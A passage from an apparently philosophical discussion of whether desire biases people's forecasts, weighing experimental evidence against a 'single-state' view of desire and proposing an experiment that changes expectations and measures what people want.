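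A planner does worse if its forecasts are biased towards what it prefers. If people had a general bias of this kind, it should have appeared with beads and cards, grown with the size of the loss, and appeared for gains as well as losses. A bias may still exist that is small or limited to particular settings. Engelmann and colleagues found that people who showed more bias in one half of an experiment tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of about 0.5, so individuals may differ in how biased their forecasts are.

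This evidence counts most against the broad single-state view, because that view makes the effect of desire on expectation part of what desire is. Even where the bias is reliable, it is often only a few percentage points, although participants presumably wanted very much to avoid the shock. The evidence does not count against the narrower view, which concerns only states that people can bring about. Nor does it count against the theory of reflexes, because participants did not report the predictions that move an arm, and their spoken estimates of a card draw may have little to do with those predictions.

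Reversing the experiment, by changing what people expect and measuring what they want, would best separate the single-state view from biased forecasts. Researchers could convince the couple with the outdoor wedding that it will certainly rain, then ask how much they would pay for a guaranteed dry day. If they would pay as much as before, they still want a dry day after losing the expectation that the single-state view equates with wanting it.
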